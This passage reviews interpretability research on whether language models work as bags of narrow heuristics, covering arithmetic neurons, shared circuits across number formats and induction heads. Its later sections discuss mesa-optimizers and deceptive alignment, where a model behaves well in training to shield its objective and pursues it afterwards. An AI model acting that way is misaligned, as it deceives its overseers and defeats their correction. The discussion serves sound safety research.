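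Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of such patterns and found that 91 percent of the important neurons matched at least one. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even. These neurons often supply information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several patterns support each answer. Removing neurons for many of the patterns that fit a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

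On average, problems the model got wrong matched more of these heuristic neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not result from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, more general method.

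This is good evidence that these models do short arithmetic with many narrow rules. However, the researchers chose which patterns to test, so the neurons might also fit an untested description. The researchers also note that models that represent each digit separately might work differently, because column addition requires separate digits.

### Arithmetic in digits and words

The neurons in that study respond to numerical values, but every prompt used digits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons when the numbers are written as words. They gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

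For each format, they estimated which MLP neurons made the model prefer its own answer over the answer it gave when plus and minus signs were swapped. Using the model's own answers let them study formats it usually got wrong. A format's circuit was the top 1 percent of neurons. The table gives the circuits' overlap as an average Jaccard similarity. The last column shows how strongly a model's overlap correlated with its accuracy.

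| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Models with more overlap were better at arithmetic written in English and Spanish words.

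The digit circuit's contribution to an answer also helped predict whether a model would solve a given problem. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and were more likely to be right, but could still be wrong, when it contributed a lot. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness equally well or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit's contribution accounted for 11.0 percent of the variation in correctness on English problems and uncertainty for 11.9 percent. On Spanish problems, the circuit's contribution accounted for 5.3 percent and uncertainty for 20.4 percent.

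de Varda and colleagues did not identify what the shared neurons compute. They could be narrow rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues found. If earlier layers convert "sixty-eight" into the same internal representation as "68", a neuron for results between 150 and 180 could serve both formats. Such a neuron would be narrow in the values it covers but general in the notation it accepts. The finding is therefore compatible with a bag of heuristics, but it counts against the idea that every rule is specific to particular tokens.

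### The argument from random tokens

Arithmetic is one domain, whereas the pure heuristic account makes a claim about the whole model. A single exception would refute it, and induction heads appear to be one:

1. A narrow heuristic works only on a limited range of content, so it fails on content outside that range.
2. Induction heads continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain combinations that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training.
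3. Therefore, at least one mechanism in language models is not a narrow heuristic.
4. The pure heuristic account says that models contain only narrow heuristics, so it is false.

An induction head cannot store an independent rule for each token, such as "after 'urs', copy whatever followed 'urs' last time", because it compares tens of thousands of different tokens using queries and keys that are often only 64 or 128 numbers long. Such rules could otherwise explain how the head handles familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order, with only one rule per token instead of one per pair. Chen and colleagues' training experiments also point to one shared rule.

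The argument succeeds against the pure account as long as "narrow" refers to the range of content a mechanism can handle. It does not refute the weaker account or show that induction accounts for much of what a model does. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends little on heads that perform only induction.

### Replies to the argument

#### Induction as a simple heuristic

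A proponent can reply that matching and copying is itself a widely applicable heuristic. Induction does fit the LessWrong post's broad definition of a heuristic, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that language models use only heuristics.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic more strictly for its own task, as a cue that helps predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. If we extend this definition to other tasks, induction is a heuristic for predicting the next word of a novel, where copying is only a useful cue, but not for continuing a repeated sequence, where copying is the complete rule.

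The reply therefore works, but it makes the account less informative. If a heuristic can apply to any content, calling a model a bag of heuristics no longer implies that it will fail on unfamiliar input. The post proposes a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand a model once they have broken it down into heuristics. Induction heads offer some support for this, since researchers understand them relatively well. But a model made of simple parts may still be hard to understand, just as a person could learn little about what a computer is doing from a list of its logic gates, though each gate is simple.

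#### General routing and narrow knowledge

Another reply is that induction is general, but general components only move information, while narrow rules supply the knowledge. The arithmetic circuit fits this description well, since a few heads bring the numbers to the final position and neurons that respond to narrow patterns produce the answer. Function vectors fit it too, because a vector for capital cities works only if later layers already associate Syria with Damascus. Li and Subramani's results also support this view. They found that circuits made of neurons were much more specific to a task than circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks.

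However, routing sometimes determines the answer. In the ABA task, the model only has to work out which earlier item to copy, and it can do this with arbitrary tokens. Filter heads likewise select an item by testing it against the question. In such cases the general mechanism does much of the reasoning, although it may still use narrow knowledge, such as the fact that a peach is a fruit.

Accepting this reply means giving up the pure account, but it supports a substantial version of the weaker one. That version would predict that a model can apply a familiar operation to new content more easily than it can supply a fact or calculation for which it has no rule. No experiment has yet measured how much each of the two kinds of component contributes across a representative sample of prompts.

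#### Researchers find what they look for

General heads might also seem more important than they are because researchers design tests to find them. The test on repeated random tokens measures only copying, and the usual search for function-vector heads favours those that help with many tasks.

A biased search can make general heads look more common than they are, so studies that searched for them are not a good basis for estimating how common they are. But a biased search cannot make a narrow rule work on arbitrary content, so the bias does not account for the general heads that researchers have found. Many of these studies also confirmed their results by comparing the heads' effects with those of random heads.

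The same concern applies to evidence for heuristics. The LessWrong post acknowledges a "streetlight effect", in which researchers find more simple rules than complicated structures because simple rules are easier to recover. Nikankin and colleagues left solved examples out of their prompts to exclude components not directly involved in arithmetic. This made sense for studying calculation, but it also excluded most of the situations in which induction heads and function-vector heads would be useful.

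### Mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

The dispute matters to AI safety because some people use the heuristic account to argue that dangerous hidden goals are unlikely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. If training produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective.

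Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, and the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models of the time were probably similar, in that training had done most of the optimization and left behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

They expected this to change as tasks became more varied. In their simplified model, training has a total optimization budget P, and the trained system will face N situations that each require a different policy. Giving the system the ability to do x units of optimization for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest of the budget over all N situations. The total for each situation is

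(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best value of x is 1, so each situation gets 49.5 units from training and 1 from the system's own search. With 200 situations, the best value is 10, which uses all 1,000 units. Each situation then gets 10 units from search, twice as many as training alone could provide. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why variety might favour search over ready-made rules.

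The greatest concern is deceptive alignment. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes this as a model looking aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned for instrumental reasons. For example, a model might behave well to keep its objective from being changed, then pursue that objective once training ends.

#### The argument from heuristics

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay responding to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, denies that training is likely to produce such a model. It argues that an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal even if the AI has no real goal.

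The essay also argues against the idea that a model would have a "goal slot" whose contents could be changed so that the rest of the system pursued the new goal. Such a design is inefficient because the system must keep information that is useless for its current goal but might help with another. Training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

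The pure heuristic account, in which a model consists only of narrow rules, can support an argument that models cannot deceive. The reasoning is that deception requires a model to pursue one objective across many unfamiliar situations, and narrow rules would fail outside the situations they came from. If the account is false, this argument loses its support.

### Why a reusable operation is not a goal

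Induction heads weaken the argument from narrowness without providing evidence of a mesa-optimizer. An induction head scores every earlier position in the text by similarity, favours the best match, and copies the result. Although this might sound like a search, the head makes the comparison only once, and it does not evaluate actions or plans by how well their outcomes would serve an objective. If the head's comparison counted as optimization, so would almost anything an attention head does, and the term would no longer distinguish the systems that concern Hubinger and colleagues.

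A function vector is closer to a goal slot, since replacing it can make the same later layers perform a different task. This shows that ordinary training can partly separate the choice of task from its execution, which weakens the claim that such separation takes too many resources to expect. But the essay's objection is to full separation, and function vectors are far from fully separate because they often depend on the format of the prompt.

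The vector also specifies an operation, such as giving an antonym, rather than an outcome for the model to pursue. A model with an antonym vector does not try to make future text contain antonyms, nor does it resist a change of task. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the task persists as an objective once the vector is gone.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training usually improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach an optimizer if most of the algorithm must be in place before it helps. The parts of an induction circuit also do little alone, but training still assembles them because even a weak version of the circuit helps slightly. A search algorithm might be much more complicated and have no useful weak version for training to improve.

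### Evidence of learned optimization

Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of mesa-optimization in their 2022 study. Their experiments were about induction heads, so this is only weak evidence that models contain no optimizers. They also warned that in-context learning would be an obvious route for hidden optimization in future, because it can change a model's behaviour after training.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, found evidence of optimization in small transformers that predict sequences of vectors. In the simplest case, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the model must infer it from the sequence itself.

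The researchers proposed that the model does this by fitting a temporary linear rule Φ, which exists only in its activations. The early layers pair each vector sⱼ with its successor, and later layers adjust Φ to reduce the squared error

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φ sⱼ‖²

A version with single numbers shows how this differs from induction. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The prediction for the next number rises from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching 8. An induction head would instead match 4 to the most similar earlier number, 2, and copy the number that followed it, predicting 4.

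Models with a single attention layer and no softmax carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. As contexts got longer, the error of a seven-layer model fell in almost the same way as the error of a related algorithm run for seven steps, and linear probes predicted the next vector better from later layers. Other algorithms might produce similar results.

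The first layer in these models brings neighbouring items together, as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The induction head then concentrates on the best matches, whereas the optimizer uses all the pairs to fit a rule. A general component can therefore support either copying or optimization, and finding one in a model is not enough to tell which the model performs.

von Oswald and colleagues present their result as a toy example of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting. The objective they identified is prediction error on the current sequence, which is very close to the training objective. Their models therefore show that training on prediction can produce an optimizer, but not that it produces one with a conflicting goal or any reason to deceive.

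### Arguments that do not depend on narrowness

General mechanisms do not affect sceptics' other arguments against deceptive alignment. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah doubts that future AI systems will be well described as an objective function plus a world model. In the passage quoted by the LessWrong post, Shah adds that even increasingly general heuristics will not separate naturally into an objective, a world model and search. Induction heads fit that prediction because they are general but have no objective.

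The main argument of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also does not depend on narrowness, and even relies on generalization. Carlsmith had suggested that deceptive models might be likely because many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training. The essay argues that the same reasoning would predict that networks fail on new data, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than generalize. Yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems can solve others. The number of possible goals therefore does not show which ones training will produce, though the argument does not rule out deceptive ones.

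The essay adds that an internal objective might not govern what a system does. Its example is a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the planner would probably find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than plot to blackmail the hospital. This is a plausible account of that system, but it depends on the classifier being trained only on past medical plans. A more capable model might learn an objective that better represents the consequences of its actions.

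Heuristics do not rule out deceptive alignment either. The LessWrong post accepts that enough heuristics can approximate any function, so almost any high-level behaviour could emerge from them, including search for an objective. The post also suggests that different heuristics would probably be active in a deceptive model than in an honest one, even when both gave the same answer. If so, researchers might be able to detect deception from a model's activations, but they would first need to know which heuristics to look for.
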